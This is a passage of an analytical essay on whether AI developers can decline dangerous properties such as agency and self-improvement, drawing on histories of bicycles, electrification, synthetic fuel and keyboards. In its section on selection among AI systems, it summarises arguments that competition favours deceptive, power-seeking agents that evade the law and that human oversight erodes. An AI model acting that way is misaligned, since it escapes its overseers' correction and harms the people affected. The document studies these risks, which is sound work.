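People are similarly divided over self-improvement. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that MIRI fears it as the process by which humans drop out of research and lose control, while the investor Marc Andreessen celebrates it as part of a self-reinforcing cycle of growth. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms to marginalised communities, asks instead who a technology serves, and argues that not building it is a legitimate choice. Many engineers see partial self-improvement as just a tool that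 writes code.

Disagreement over words doesn't prove that the technology's design is still unsettled. The dispute about bicycles mattered because the groups wanted machines of different shapes. In AI, one would look for lasting differences between products, such as some agents waiting for approval at every step and others not. One would also look for rhetorical closure, which would occur if a company advertised that a person approves each action and buyers then treated the problem of control as solved. Whether it is solved depends on whether the person still exercises judgement, which was Conitzer's worry about approval.

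### How people argue that AI is inevitable

If groups settle a technology's form partly by persuading one another, then claiming that nobody has a choice is one way to influence the outcome. The Mechanize essay makes this claim unusually bluntly, and three recent studies examine such claims more broadly.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea through a century of texts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Later versions came from the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and, recently, the chief executives Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute between believers and sceptics depends on questions that technical expertise can't settle: whether intelligence must be biological, how far back a forecaster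 should look for trends, and whether growth will be exponential.

Surveys of experts have the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys in *Superintelligence*, and Fisher and Severini point out that one of them had a response rate of 31% and drew about 68% of its respondents from conferences the pollsters ran. The sceptics' curves have been no more reliable. Theodore Modis, who has spent a career fitting S-shaped curves to history, expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

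This is good evidence against trusting long-run curves in either direction. But a forecaster can expect powerful AI based on what models have done in the past few years, without believing in any law of history. Fisher and Severini also ask whether AI will transform society, which is a different question from whether anyone could have left out a particular property.

Oldenburg and Papyshev take one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and DAIR's *Research Philosophy*. They compare the texts on their visions of the future, their values, their views of science and how much they leave to human choice. They conclude that all three present the future as fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. They admit that three texts give only a snapshot, and that they can't show how such ideas reach policymakers. Another problem with calling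 all three deterministic is that MIRI's forecast is conditional. MIRI predicts disaster if nobody intervenes and asks governments to build an "off switch", which assumes that governments can refuse. If every warning of the form "this will happen unless we act" counts as determinism, almost all political texts are deterministic.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000 words) by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. He finds the same four moves in both. Each writer makes prophecies after denying that he is a prophet, places AI at the end of a long historical progression, mentions risks without weakening his optimism, and makes companies like his own seem necessary without discussing their commercial interests. Altman sums up years of contested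 research bets as "deep learning worked", which presents a series of decisions as a fact about the world.

Barkett thinks the two competitors sound alike because their companies share a position, though he accepts that imitation or market pressure may account for part of the likeness. Two essays in one genre are too little evidence to separate these explanations. A simpler explanation is that both men were reassuring investors and regulators, which Barkett calls incomplete but not wrong. He says he has no evidence on whether readers believed them. Amodei is also more careful than the label of inevitability suggests, since he describes the spread of democratic values as at least a "statistical tendency".

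Studies of this kind show how people talk about AI, which isn't enough to establish what they could have built. A chief executive may call AI inevitable to raise money even when a rival really is weeks from releasing the same system. Learning whether a different agent was possible requires the sort of evidence MacKenzie collected from missile designers, such as abandoned prototypes, budgets and the reasons engineers gave for their choices, and none of the three studies has it.

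### Whether talk of a race helps to make the race

Believing that an outcome is inevitable might still help cause it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) takes the standard illustration, a bank run, from the sociologist Robert Merton. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money, and the bank fails. MacKenzie's technical example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip. Manufacturers helped make it true by using it to decide what to invest in. He adds that belief isn't enough, because many technological prophecies fail when they meet physical or social obstacles.

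In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished two dangers that people tend to confuse. One is an actual race, in which competitors cut corners on safety. The other is talk of a race, which can lead to corner-cutting or conflict on its own. They suggested that researchers look for ways to describe AI development that encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a US–China race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warned that it could be self-fulfilling.

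The Transformer article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, supplies much of the evidence. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions in government money and that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks). One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Yet China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries.

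If China's government is not racing towards AGI, the prophecy of a race has not yet fulfilled itself there, however often Americans have repeated it. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want AGI, but they might have wanted it without any talk of a race. Belief in a race can also slow AI down. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 in large part because it feared China. It wanted the restrictions to hold a competitor back. Others think the talk of a race is broadly accurate. A 2026 working paper from the Hoover Institution describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks key parts of the story deserve closer examination.

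To show that race talk speeds up a race, one would need evidence that the belief came before the spending and changed it. Internal records might show that a company released a feature early because it wrongly expected a rival to do so. If the belief matters, comparable developers with different beliefs about their rivals should also behave differently. This is hard to test across countries, because Chinese companies spend far less than American ones but also have fewer chips and less capital. In a cleaner test, researchers could give a random half of a group of officials or engineers accurate information about a rival's plans, then ask everyone how long a delay they would accept. Even that would measure only what people say they would do. The most convincing evidence would be a case where a developer slowed down after a false belief about a rival was corrected.

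There is already a little evidence of harm to cooperation. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the 2025 American action plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark isn't enough to judge the size of the effect, and Transformer also notes reports that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

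### Power, consequences and cost

The political theorist Langdon Winner is a leading critic of the constructivist programme. His 1993 article *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* began, according to AcaWiki, as a presidential speech to the Society for Philosophy and Technology. Winner accepted that people shape technologies, but objected that constructivists explain how a technology came about without examining how it then affects the people who live with it. This omission is serious for a dangerous property, because we can explain how AI systems came to have agency without establishing whether they should have it.

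Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. An investigator who finds groups by listening to what people say about a machine will miss those who have said nothing, perhaps because nobody asked them. For example, someone whose claim for benefits will be rejected by an AI agent next year has no view of agents yet. Only some of the groups that do speak control budgets. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a critique that draws on organisational sociology and political economy, argues for adding such structural differences to the analysis, and Pinch himself has conceded that the early work neglected them.

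The defence is strongest on the moral point. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* replies to Winner that refusing to explain success by efficiency alone does not make all technologies equally acceptable. People can still judge a design against a particular goal, but they must state and defend that goal. The reply is weaker on power. An investigator can add the silent groups to the list, but this gives them no influence, and in AI a few companies and their large customers plainly have more influence than everyone else.

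A different objection matters more for declining a feature. "It could have been otherwise" does not say at what cost. Let *C*(*d*) be the least that a decision-maker would have to give up, in money, users or security, to delay a property by *d*. Showing that a choice existed shows only that *C*(*d*) is finite. Whether anyone would have made that choice depends on whether

*C*(*d*) ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the most that the decision-maker is willing to bear. A company that could have avoided building agents only by going bankrupt had a choice in a sense that interests almost nobody.

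The constructivist's best answer is that how much a group loses by refusing a feature depends on what it wants the technology for. The Navy planned to hit cities, so it lost little by refusing the extra accuracy that the Air Force valued highly for hitting silos. The Navy also had an advantage that a company rarely has, because the Air Force, on the same side, already had accurate missiles. A group whose rivals have the feature may lose far more by refusing it.

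### Predictions about declining a feature

On this account, developers can most easily leave out a feature while groups still disagree about what the technology is for and at least one powerful group wants it for a purpose that doesn't need the feature. A hospital that wants a second opinion on scans has little use for an AI that acts unsupervised, so a developer selling mainly to hospitals would lose little by leaving that ability out. Developers with different customers should therefore build systems that stay different, whereas determinism predicts that their systems will converge. Once most buyers expect autonomy, removing it from one product will achieve little unless someone also changes what buyers regard as a good product.

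The history of the air tyre suggests that a refusal may also fail when the rejected feature is given a new purpose. A company might decline to let its agents act without approval when the reason is convenience, then accept the same feature when someone presents it as necessary for defence against cyberattack. A refusal should last longer if the company rules out the property itself, for every use.

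If the account is right, changing what developers believe about their rivals should change what they build, even when the technology and the market stay the same. It would count against the account if developers with different customers, purposes and beliefs all adopted the same property within months of its becoming feasible, including those whose main buyers had not asked for it.

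## Technological momentum and path dependence

The historian Thomas Hughes thought constructivists and determinists were describing different stages in a technology's life. People can shape a technology fairly easily when it is young, and as it grows it increasingly shapes them. Hughes called this growing influence technological momentum. He introduced the idea in a 1969 article and developed it in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification. The Frailest Thing places his 1994 essay between two extremes, but his theory also makes a prediction that neither extreme makes, which is that the same refusal should be harder the later someone makes it.

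### How a system gains mass

Hughes studied whole systems rather than single machines. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he included investment banks, university departments, regulators and public opinion in the electric power system, along with turbines and high-voltage grids. In *American Genesis* he extended the list to mines, factories and brokerage houses. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, quote his definition of momentum as a "mass of technological, organizational and attitudinal components" that tends to keep its growth and direction. Hughes thought such a system depends on the people who own the plant, hold the jobs or have the training, and who keep it growing because they benefit from it.

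London's electricity supply early in the twentieth century shows how much politics could still shape a technology at that stage. The city had 65 electrical utilities, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies, while Chicago had one cheap system with a few large power stations. British science and engineering were as good as American, so Hughes looked to Parliament for the cause. Laws passed from 1882 onwards kept electricity companies within the old parish and county boundaries, because local governments could not control a system that crossed those boundaries. According to American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with Hughes, nervous small-town councils held up electrification for many years in Victorian England.

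American utilities show the later stage. Chicago had 20 competing electricity suppliers in 1892, and by 1907 Samuel Insull had combined them into a near-monopoly. Larger turbines made power cheaper, which sold more appliances, and the higher demand justified still larger turbines. Insull had sought state regulation since 1898 because it would reassure his lenders and protect him from a takeover by the city. Hirsh and Sovacool describe how banks profited from lending to the utilities, manufacturers from equipping them and universities from training their engineers, and by the 1920s hardly anyone with influence over the system had a reason to want a different one.

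### Reverse salients

Hughes also explained that engineers in a growing system decide what to work on next by looking for reverse salients, parts that have fallen behind and hold back the whole system. He took the term from battlefield maps, where one section of an advancing line may lag behind the rest. His example is the ship's compass. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, and both disturbed the magnetic compass. Naval guns were also gaining range, so a small error in a compass reading now produced a large miss. Elmer Sperry and other inventors worked on the problem with funding driven by an arms race. By the eve of the First World War, they had developed the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not affect.

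In this story, warships became deadlier because inventors fixed a faulty part, and nobody had to decide that they should. Much work on AI agents probably feels similar to the people doing it. An engineer who improves an agent's memory, or stops it losing track of a long task, is fixing a defect and may never think of the work as a choice about agency. The same reasoning can make a safeguard look like a defect. If an agent finishes a job in a minute and then waits an hour for someone to approve it, the approval looks like a defect only to people who have already settled on speed as the goal, which is the constructivist's point about who defines "working better".

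### From ammonia to petrol

Hughes's original case was hydrogenation, the chemical addition of hydrogen, in Germany. Between 1909 and 1913, Carl Bosch and colleagues at the chemical company BASF turned Fritz Haber's laboratory method of making ammonia into an industrial process. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, reports that they tested 2,500 substances in about 6,500 experiments to find a cheap catalyst. Hydrogen at high pressure made ordinary steel brittle, so they lined the reactor with low-carbon steel and drilled small holes in the outer wall to let out the gas that seeped through the lining. BASF opened plants at Oppau in 1913 and Leuna in 1917, and by the end of the First World War the two could make 620 tonnes of ammonia a day.

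BASF now had costly plant and a staff with rare skills, and Hughes argued that these people looked for new ways to use both. They began making methanol at high pressure in 1923, as BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung* records. They then turned to making petrol from coal, an idea Friedrich Bergius had patented in 1913. Bergius had not studied catalysts, and his petrol was poor. Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, writes that ammonia had taught the Germans how to make hydrogen cheaply from coal, run a factory at high pressure, and use catalysts, all of which they could now apply to petrol. Chemists at Leuna corrected the faults in Bergius's process in 1925 and 1926, around the time BASF merged into the combine IG Farben, and the first tank car of coal petrol left the works in 1927.

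Then the Depression brought down the price of ordinary petrol. IG Farben had spent enormous sums and needed a buyer who would pay above the market price. It was already negotiating guarantees with the last government before Hitler's. In 1932 two of its managers visited Hitler, who assured them that the Nazi press would stop attacking synthetic oil. On 14 December 1933, according to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the company and the Nazi economics ministry signed an agreement that guaranteed both the price and the volume of its petrol sales. Krammer says the agreement was for ten years and required IG Farben, in return, to raise output to 350,000 tonnes a year by the end of 1935.

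The company's own history of Leuna, an exhibit in the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *The Meeting of Defendants Buetefisch and Gattineau with Hitler in November 1932*, introduces the men behind the petrol with the words "historic compulsion", which flatters them. Momentum explains rather well why a company with ammonia plants moved on to petrol and then wanted a state to guarantee its sales, but not why the state was Hitler's. In Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries also had ammonia plants, took up coal petrol and needed government help, which Parliament gave it in 1934 as a tax preference for home-produced fuel. The same kind of momentum led to different results in the two countries because of political events that no chemist controlled.

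Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, calls Hughes's article excellent and path-breaking, but thinks his own account of the decision has superseded it. He portrays Bosch as an opponent of the Nazis whose work nevertheless made the industry useful to them. IG Farben's investment in synthetic fuel had made the contract attractive, but Hayes cites evidence that the company still had not recovered its costs by 1945.

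### Path dependence, lock-in and the dilemma of control

Path dependence and lock-in are easy to mistake for momentum. A process is path-dependent when early events, even small ones, change which outcome people reach and how difficult it is to leave. Lock-in occurs when leaving has become so difficult that few people do it. People can usually return to a rejected alternative with enough effort, so the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's description of path dependence in *Momentum* as leaving no way back is too strong for most cases. The Society Pages compares momentum to "legacy" software, which a company can replace only with a lot of effort, and whose replacement has to include some of the old system.

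Momentum differs from both because it involves growth. The standard typewriter keyboard is locked in, but no one is trying to expand its use. In Germany in 1925, few customers depended on petrol made from coal by hydrogenation, so dropping the process would have inconvenienced almost nobody outside the company, yet skilled people were pushing hard to expand it. A dangerous property with momentum is therefore likely to be hard to remove from its existing uses and also to spread into new ones.

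In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma of control, in which people can change a technology easily before they know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. The textbook *Technology in Society* describes the ability to control effects as inversely related to the ability to anticipate them. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct later. A developer could follow this advice by keeping an approval step in an agent's software even when most customers turn it off.

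The dilemma only partly fits AI. In 1965, people could have refused to build I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine without giving anything up, but nobody knew which machine that would be. A general warning about self-improvement gave developers no reason to leave any particular feature out of a program, and by the time people could identify the features to leave out, companies were earning money from them.

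### Why refusal gets dearer

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of how an early lead can decide a contest between two technologies, A and B. People choose between them one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and getting one's favourite is worth 2 units. Each technology also gains 1 unit of value for each person who has already adopted it, for example because there are more spare parts and more people who know how to use it.

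Suppose that *n*<sub>A</sub> people have chosen A and *n*<sub>B</sub> have chosen B. Someone who prefers B gets *n*<sub>A</sub> from choosing A and 2 + *n*<sub>B</sub> from choosing B, and so chooses A whenever

*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > 2.

Once technology A has three more adopters than B, even people who prefer B choose A, and A's lead grows with every new adopter. If people choose their own favourite when the two options are equally attractive, one technology gains this lead after nine adopters on average, and A and B are equally likely to win. The first three adopters can decide the outcome for everyone after them if they happen to prefer the same technology.

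Suppose a government or a charity wants to win people back to B. If A leads by *L*, it must pay just over *L* − 2 to someone who prefers B, or just over *L* + 2 to someone who prefers A. Each successful payment reduces the lead by one, which makes the next slightly cheaper, but the total cost rises roughly with the square of the initial lead. The figures below assume that only people who prefer B arrive.

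| A's lead | Payment to the next adopter | Total payments to bring the lead back to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 36 |
| 20 | 18 | 171 |

The winner can also be the worse technology. If B gained 2 units per adopter and A only 1, almost everyone would eventually be better off with B, yet three early adopters who preferred A would still lock A in.

The model leaves out that real buyers look ahead, companies cut prices to gain an early lead, and the benefit of having more users usually levels off. The last point matters most for refusal. If the benefit from other users could never exceed 2 units, people who preferred B would keep choosing it and both technologies would survive. So a buyer with a strong enough reason to want an AI that waits for approval, such as a hospital that would be liable for the AI's mistakes, could keep such products on sale however many other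 businesses bought autonomous agents.

### The keyboard dispute

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) treats its survival against the Dvorak layout as an instance of momentum. In 1985, the economist Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, and that offices kept buying QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within about ten days. Almost nobody switched, and David concluded that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard.

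Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this conclusion in 1990. They found that the Navy's tests were badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. In a more careful study for the US government in 1956, typists needed more than 25 days of retraining on the new layout just to recover their old speed. Later studies found that Dvorak's advantage was a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that if switching had paid for itself in ten days, some employer would have done it and made money.

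Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about the facts of the keyboard case, and it is poor evidence that markets lock in bad products. But their argument works only when the person who would pay for the switch also gets the benefit. The harm from a dangerous AI property falls largely on people other than the buyer. A business can be right that an autonomous agent is the best product for it to buy, and no rival seller will make a profit by offering protection to strangers. The most useful part of David's account for AI is that skills and machines reinforce each other, which doesn't depend on QWERTY being inferior.

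### What people have built around AI

Most AI spending doesn't make any particular property more likely, because the same data centres and chips can run a chatbot that only answers questions or an agent equally well. But the commitments are large and long-term. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl agreed to develop a single data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion, most of it borrowed. Meta's first leases last only four years, but it promised to compensate the owners, up to a cap, if it left during the first 16 years and the site had lost value.

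Borrowing of this kind supports agency indirectly. Lenders want repayment and shareholders have paid for growth (the chipmaker Nvidia reached a value of $5 trillion in the same month), so the companies need high-revenue products. The money could pay for any kind of AI, but if agents earn the most, the companies have a reason to build agents. They would have just as strong a reason to build assistants that wait for approval if those earned as much. Similarly, IG Farben's costs in 1932 meant that it needed a buyer but did not determine which one.

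Other investments are useful mainly for building agents. Developers train agents in simulated workplaces, such as a copy of an online shop or an accounting program, where the agents complete tasks and software scores the results. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these training environments over the following year. Mechanize, a company whose founders wrote that AI's future is already settled, builds such environments. A company that stopped developing agents would have little use for most of this work.

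Tool standards come closest to Arthur's model. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect a model to outside software and data, in November 2024, and its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Every software company that supports the standard makes every compatible agent more useful, which gives the next company more reason to support it. But a chatbot can also use the protocol to look things up, so even here some of the investment would still be useful if AI systems weren't agents.

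Partial self-improvement becomes hard to reverse mainly because it changes how people work. Once AI writes most of a company's code, as it does at Anthropic, the company arranges its teams and deadlines around that, and its engineers get less practice at programming. Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how engineers now write specifications for agents to carry out, and how the agents use tests and logs to decide what to do next. She expects this to create new economic and technological path dependencies. To return to human programmers, the company would have to hire more of them and rebuild lost habits when its plans already assumed the faster pace.

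Full self-improvement has hardly any investment of its own so far, since no company has yet organised its work around AI that needs no people. It may not need much, because anyone attempting it could use the training environments, automated tests and computing clusters built for partial self-improvement, much as BASF used its ammonia equipment to make petrol.

### Measuring momentum beforehand

A sceptic can object that momentum is only a name for what has already happened. If a technology survives an attempt to stop it, historians say it had high momentum, and if it collapses, they say its momentum had faded. People can use the idea to make predictions only if they can measure momentum before they know the outcome, and three measurements would help considerably.

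The obvious one is sunk capital, but the amount spent is the wrong figure. A sensible company ignores money that it can't get back and asks what it would lose from now on. Let *V*<sub>1</sub> be what its assets are worth if it keeps a feature and *V*<sub>0</sub> what they are worth in their best use without it. The capital tied to the feature is

*K* = *V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>0</sub>.

To take invented figures, a $10 billion data centre might still be worth $9 billion if AI were used only for chatbots. Only $1 billion of its value would then depend on agency. The same amount would depend on agency in a $1 billion set of training environments with no other use, although the total investment is a tenth as large. Headlines about total spending therefore exaggerate how committed anyone is to agency in particular.

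Switching cost is easier to observe. Researchers could pay a sample of businesses to replace an autonomous agent with a version that asks for approval, and record how many weeks the change took and how much output fell. The third measure is dependent jobs, which would include building and selling the feature as well as jobs at firms that have reorganised around it. Hughes would expect the people in these jobs to defend the feature. Sperry found that established manufacturers would rarely abandon a product line they had invested skill and money in, so he often had to set up a new company to make his inventions.

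If researchers recorded all three every year for several features, they could check whether companies found it harder to drop the features that had scored higher beforehand. The test would be imperfect because *V*<sub>0</sub> depends on whether rivals keep the feature, and there is no obvious way to add jobs to dollars. The most convincing comparisons would therefore be between features that rank in the same order on every measure. Even a rough yearly record would be better than scoring the features afterwards.

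### How momentum ends

In 1970 an American electric utility would have scored very high on all of these measures, but within about a decade the system was changing direction. Hirsh and Sovacool trace the change to several causes that coincided. Turbines stopped becoming more efficient, and generating units above 1,000 megawatts kept breaking down. Fuel prices rose after 1973, and demand, which had grown by 7% a year for half a century, fell for a time. Then in 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act. One obscure provision encouraged small plants that produced both electricity and useful heat, and a related one encouraged work on solar and wind power. The cost of solar electricity fell by about 70% between 1980 and 1995. Independent producers began to compete with the utilities, and legislators began to question why utilities should be monopolies.

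Hughes allowed for reversals like this through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion". *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) adds a stage of decline to his account, citing electric streetcars in the United States and coal in Britain. These cases show a limit of any measurement, because a high score in 1970 would have indicated how large a shock it would take to change the utilities, but not that one was coming.

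The utilities lost ground because another source could supply the same electricity and the law let it into the market. This suggests that weakening agency in particular would require giving buyers a less autonomous product that does nearly the same work, and probably a rule that gives that product some protection while it improves. A shock such as a financial crash might slow data centre construction, but it would slow every kind of AI, and a company short of money might rely even more on its best-selling agents.

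Momentum does not protect a company from competitors either. Feenberg describes American carmakers so committed to large vehicles that they were losing the market to Toyota. A developer that has invested heavily in one kind of AI agent could similarly lose to a rival with a different design, but if that design is just as autonomous, the change would not make AI systems less agentic.

### Declining a feature early and late

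If Hughes is right, a small group can easily refuse a feature before others have built on it. At that stage one laboratory or one cautious regulator may be enough, just as a parish council was enough to refuse electricity. Refusal would become harder as training environments, tool standards and working habits build up around the feature, even if it hasn't improved and the number of rivals is the same. Late refusals would mostly be limits, such as an approval step for payments, because a limit leaves more of the investment usable than removal does. Removing the feature altogether would take a joint decision, a good substitute or a crisis.

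If Hughes is right, the capital, skills and jobs tied to a feature should make it harder to drop, even after accounting for the gap between rivals that determinists emphasize and the disagreements about purpose that constructivists emphasize. It would count against him if companies regularly dropped features with a lot of capital, skills and jobs tied to them, easily and without a crisis, or if features that nobody had yet built on were just as hard to drop.

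The period when it was easy to change course on agency is probably over. For full self-improvement it may not be, since few jobs and little equipment depend on it yet. But a company that waits until they do may wait too long, because each investment in partial self-improvement also makes full self-improvement easier to build. BASF's engineers had similarly solved most of the hard problems of making petrol before they decided to make any.

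## How competition limits choice

Hughes argued that choice narrows because of what people have already built around a technology. But a company may feel unable to refuse a feature that nobody has built on yet, because a rival could adopt it first. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made this competitive pressure central to his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. He argued that constructivists and determinists can both be right because they study history at different scales. A historian who follows a few people for a few years mostly sees them making choices, while one who compares whole societies over centuries sees trends that nobody seems to have chosen.

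### Free choices, constrained outcomes

Dafoe described some of these trends in a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The Second World War devastated Germany and Japan, yet both returned to their prewar path of economic growth in less than a decade. Farming spread even though it probably worsened the typical person's health for thousands of years, which is hard to explain as the sum of what people wanted. Constructivists work from interviews and detailed accounts of particular decisions. Dafoe thinks these methods can explain why a machine took one form rather than another, but are badly suited to trends this large.

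Dafoe's own explanation is military-economic adaptationism, the thesis that military and economic competition selects which technologies and institutions survive. At first, most groups can ignore what a new technology makes possible. Once one group uses it to gain an advantage in war or trade, the others have to copy that group or lose resources to it. Some historians had said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

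Losing resources takes time, so how much competition limits choice depends on the length of the period. Suppose a society that forgoes a technology shrinks by 5% a year relative to a rival that adopts it. After two years it still has about 90% of its former relative size, and a historian would find people debating the technology and rejecting it with little loss. After fifty years it has about 8%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) summarises Dafoe's argument that everyone is locally free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but competition constrains the outcome on a large scale.

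How far competition limits choice also depends on the level of detail, because competition affects only the differences that help someone win. A bicycle maker lost racing customers if its machines were slow, but probably lost few if the saddle was odd, so even a strict adaptationist can accept a social constructivist explanation of the saddle's design.

Every engineer can therefore be free while the overall result hardly changes. An engineer who won't work on agents has really declined, and so has a company that won't sell them. But a property reaches the frontier as soon as one developer puts it there. If *n* developers decide independently and each declines with probability *q*, the property stays out with probability

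*q*ⁿ.

If five developers each have an 80% chance of declining to adopt a dangerous property, and they decide independently, all five will decline only about a third of the time, even without competition. Once one developer adopts the property, refusing costs the others money, and their probability of declining, *q*, falls.

Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and a theory that competition leaves little choice is convenient for a frontier developer, but he worked it out as an academic years before he joined. A more serious objection is that people write many of the rules companies compete under. An AI agent that waits for approval may lose customers today but gain them next year if courts start holding businesses liable for what their agents do. Nobody can impose such rules on states, so the thesis should hold best for weapons and worst for products sold within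 one country. As with the Mechanize argument about bans, testing the thesis requires estimating a technology's advantage beforehand.

### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection will act on AI systems themselves, because companies and armies will adopt whichever agents do best against their rivals, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and loosely constrained. In one example, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. An agent willing to break the law has every option a law-abiding one has and a few others, so it will sometimes do better. Oversight weakens in a similar way. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without a correction they stop checking to save money.

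Selection of this kind requires three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He thinks AI systems will meet all three. He adds that change depends on the number of generations rather than years, so a population of AI systems could change very quickly. But he accepts that unprecedented coordination could end the competition and stop the process.

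Kulveit and colleagues give Hendrycks only a sentence, but they apply much the same mechanism to institutions. A company that keeps strict human oversight loses business to companies that let AI decide, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind one that doesn't. People who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". In this version, no AI system needs to be selfish. It also explains why the state may fail to restrain companies that profit from AI, since they can use the money to lobby it. Kulveit and colleagues quote an even harsher statement from a 2024 work by MacInnes and others, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

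Market selection can override people's intentions, but only if the favored agents have a large advantage or the rounds of selection are frequent. Suppose agents with some property start with 1% of a market, and in each round of buying their sales grow by a factor 10% larger than other agents' sales do. They need about 48 rounds to reach half the market. If the factor is twice as large, they need about seven. With one round a year, the first case takes about half a century and the second takes about as long as one or two governments last.

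### Whether a handful of companies can evolve

Frontier developers meet these conditions unevenly. They differ in their owners and professed values, but there are very few of them. In a population of five, one chief executive's decision or one lucky research result can outweigh a small competitive advantage. Biologists call such chance changes drift, which is strongest in small populations.

There are also few rounds of competition, if a round means that some companies fail and others replace them. Rich companies can sell an inferior product for years. Hendrycks uses web browsers to illustrate evolution outside biology, but browsers also show how slow it can be. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and retired it only in 2022, after it had become known as slow and insecure.

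AI models inherit much from earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and training environments and copy what works elsewhere. Whether a developer loses much by leaving out a feature depends on the feature and, as constructivists would expect, on what the developer's customers want it for.

Selection therefore explains more about things that exist in large numbers, such as product variants or the thousands of businesses deciding how closely to check their AI agents, than about which frontier companies exist or what they believe. Competition can still put pressure on frontier companies before any of them goes bankrupt, because their managers can foresee a loss and copy a rival to avoid it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is better suited to a few companies that anticipate one another.

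### Conitzer's game

In October 2026 Conitzer attended a meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where some participants framed full self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by taking the harmful option whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither took it. Others at the meeting rejected the comparison, so Conitzer built a small game to find out when it holds.

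Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1. Each process also does expected damage *r* to both players. Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so each player suffers 2*r* if both start. The table gives one player's payoff in each situation. The last column gives the payoffs if a second process adds no further damage.

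| | Adds up, *r* = 1/4 | Adds up, *r* = 3/4 | Adds up, *r* = 3/2 | Shared, *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this player starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the other starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the damage adds up and *r* is 1/4, starting is better whatever the other player does, and both end up with 1/2 instead of the 0 they would get by abstaining. When *r* is 3/4, starting is still better either way, since 1/4 beats 0 if the other player abstains and −1/2 beats −3/4 if the other starts. But now both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When *r* is 3/2, the damage to the player who starts exceeds the benefit, and abstaining is better whatever the other does. Players who recognise that *r* is this large don't need a treaty to abstain.

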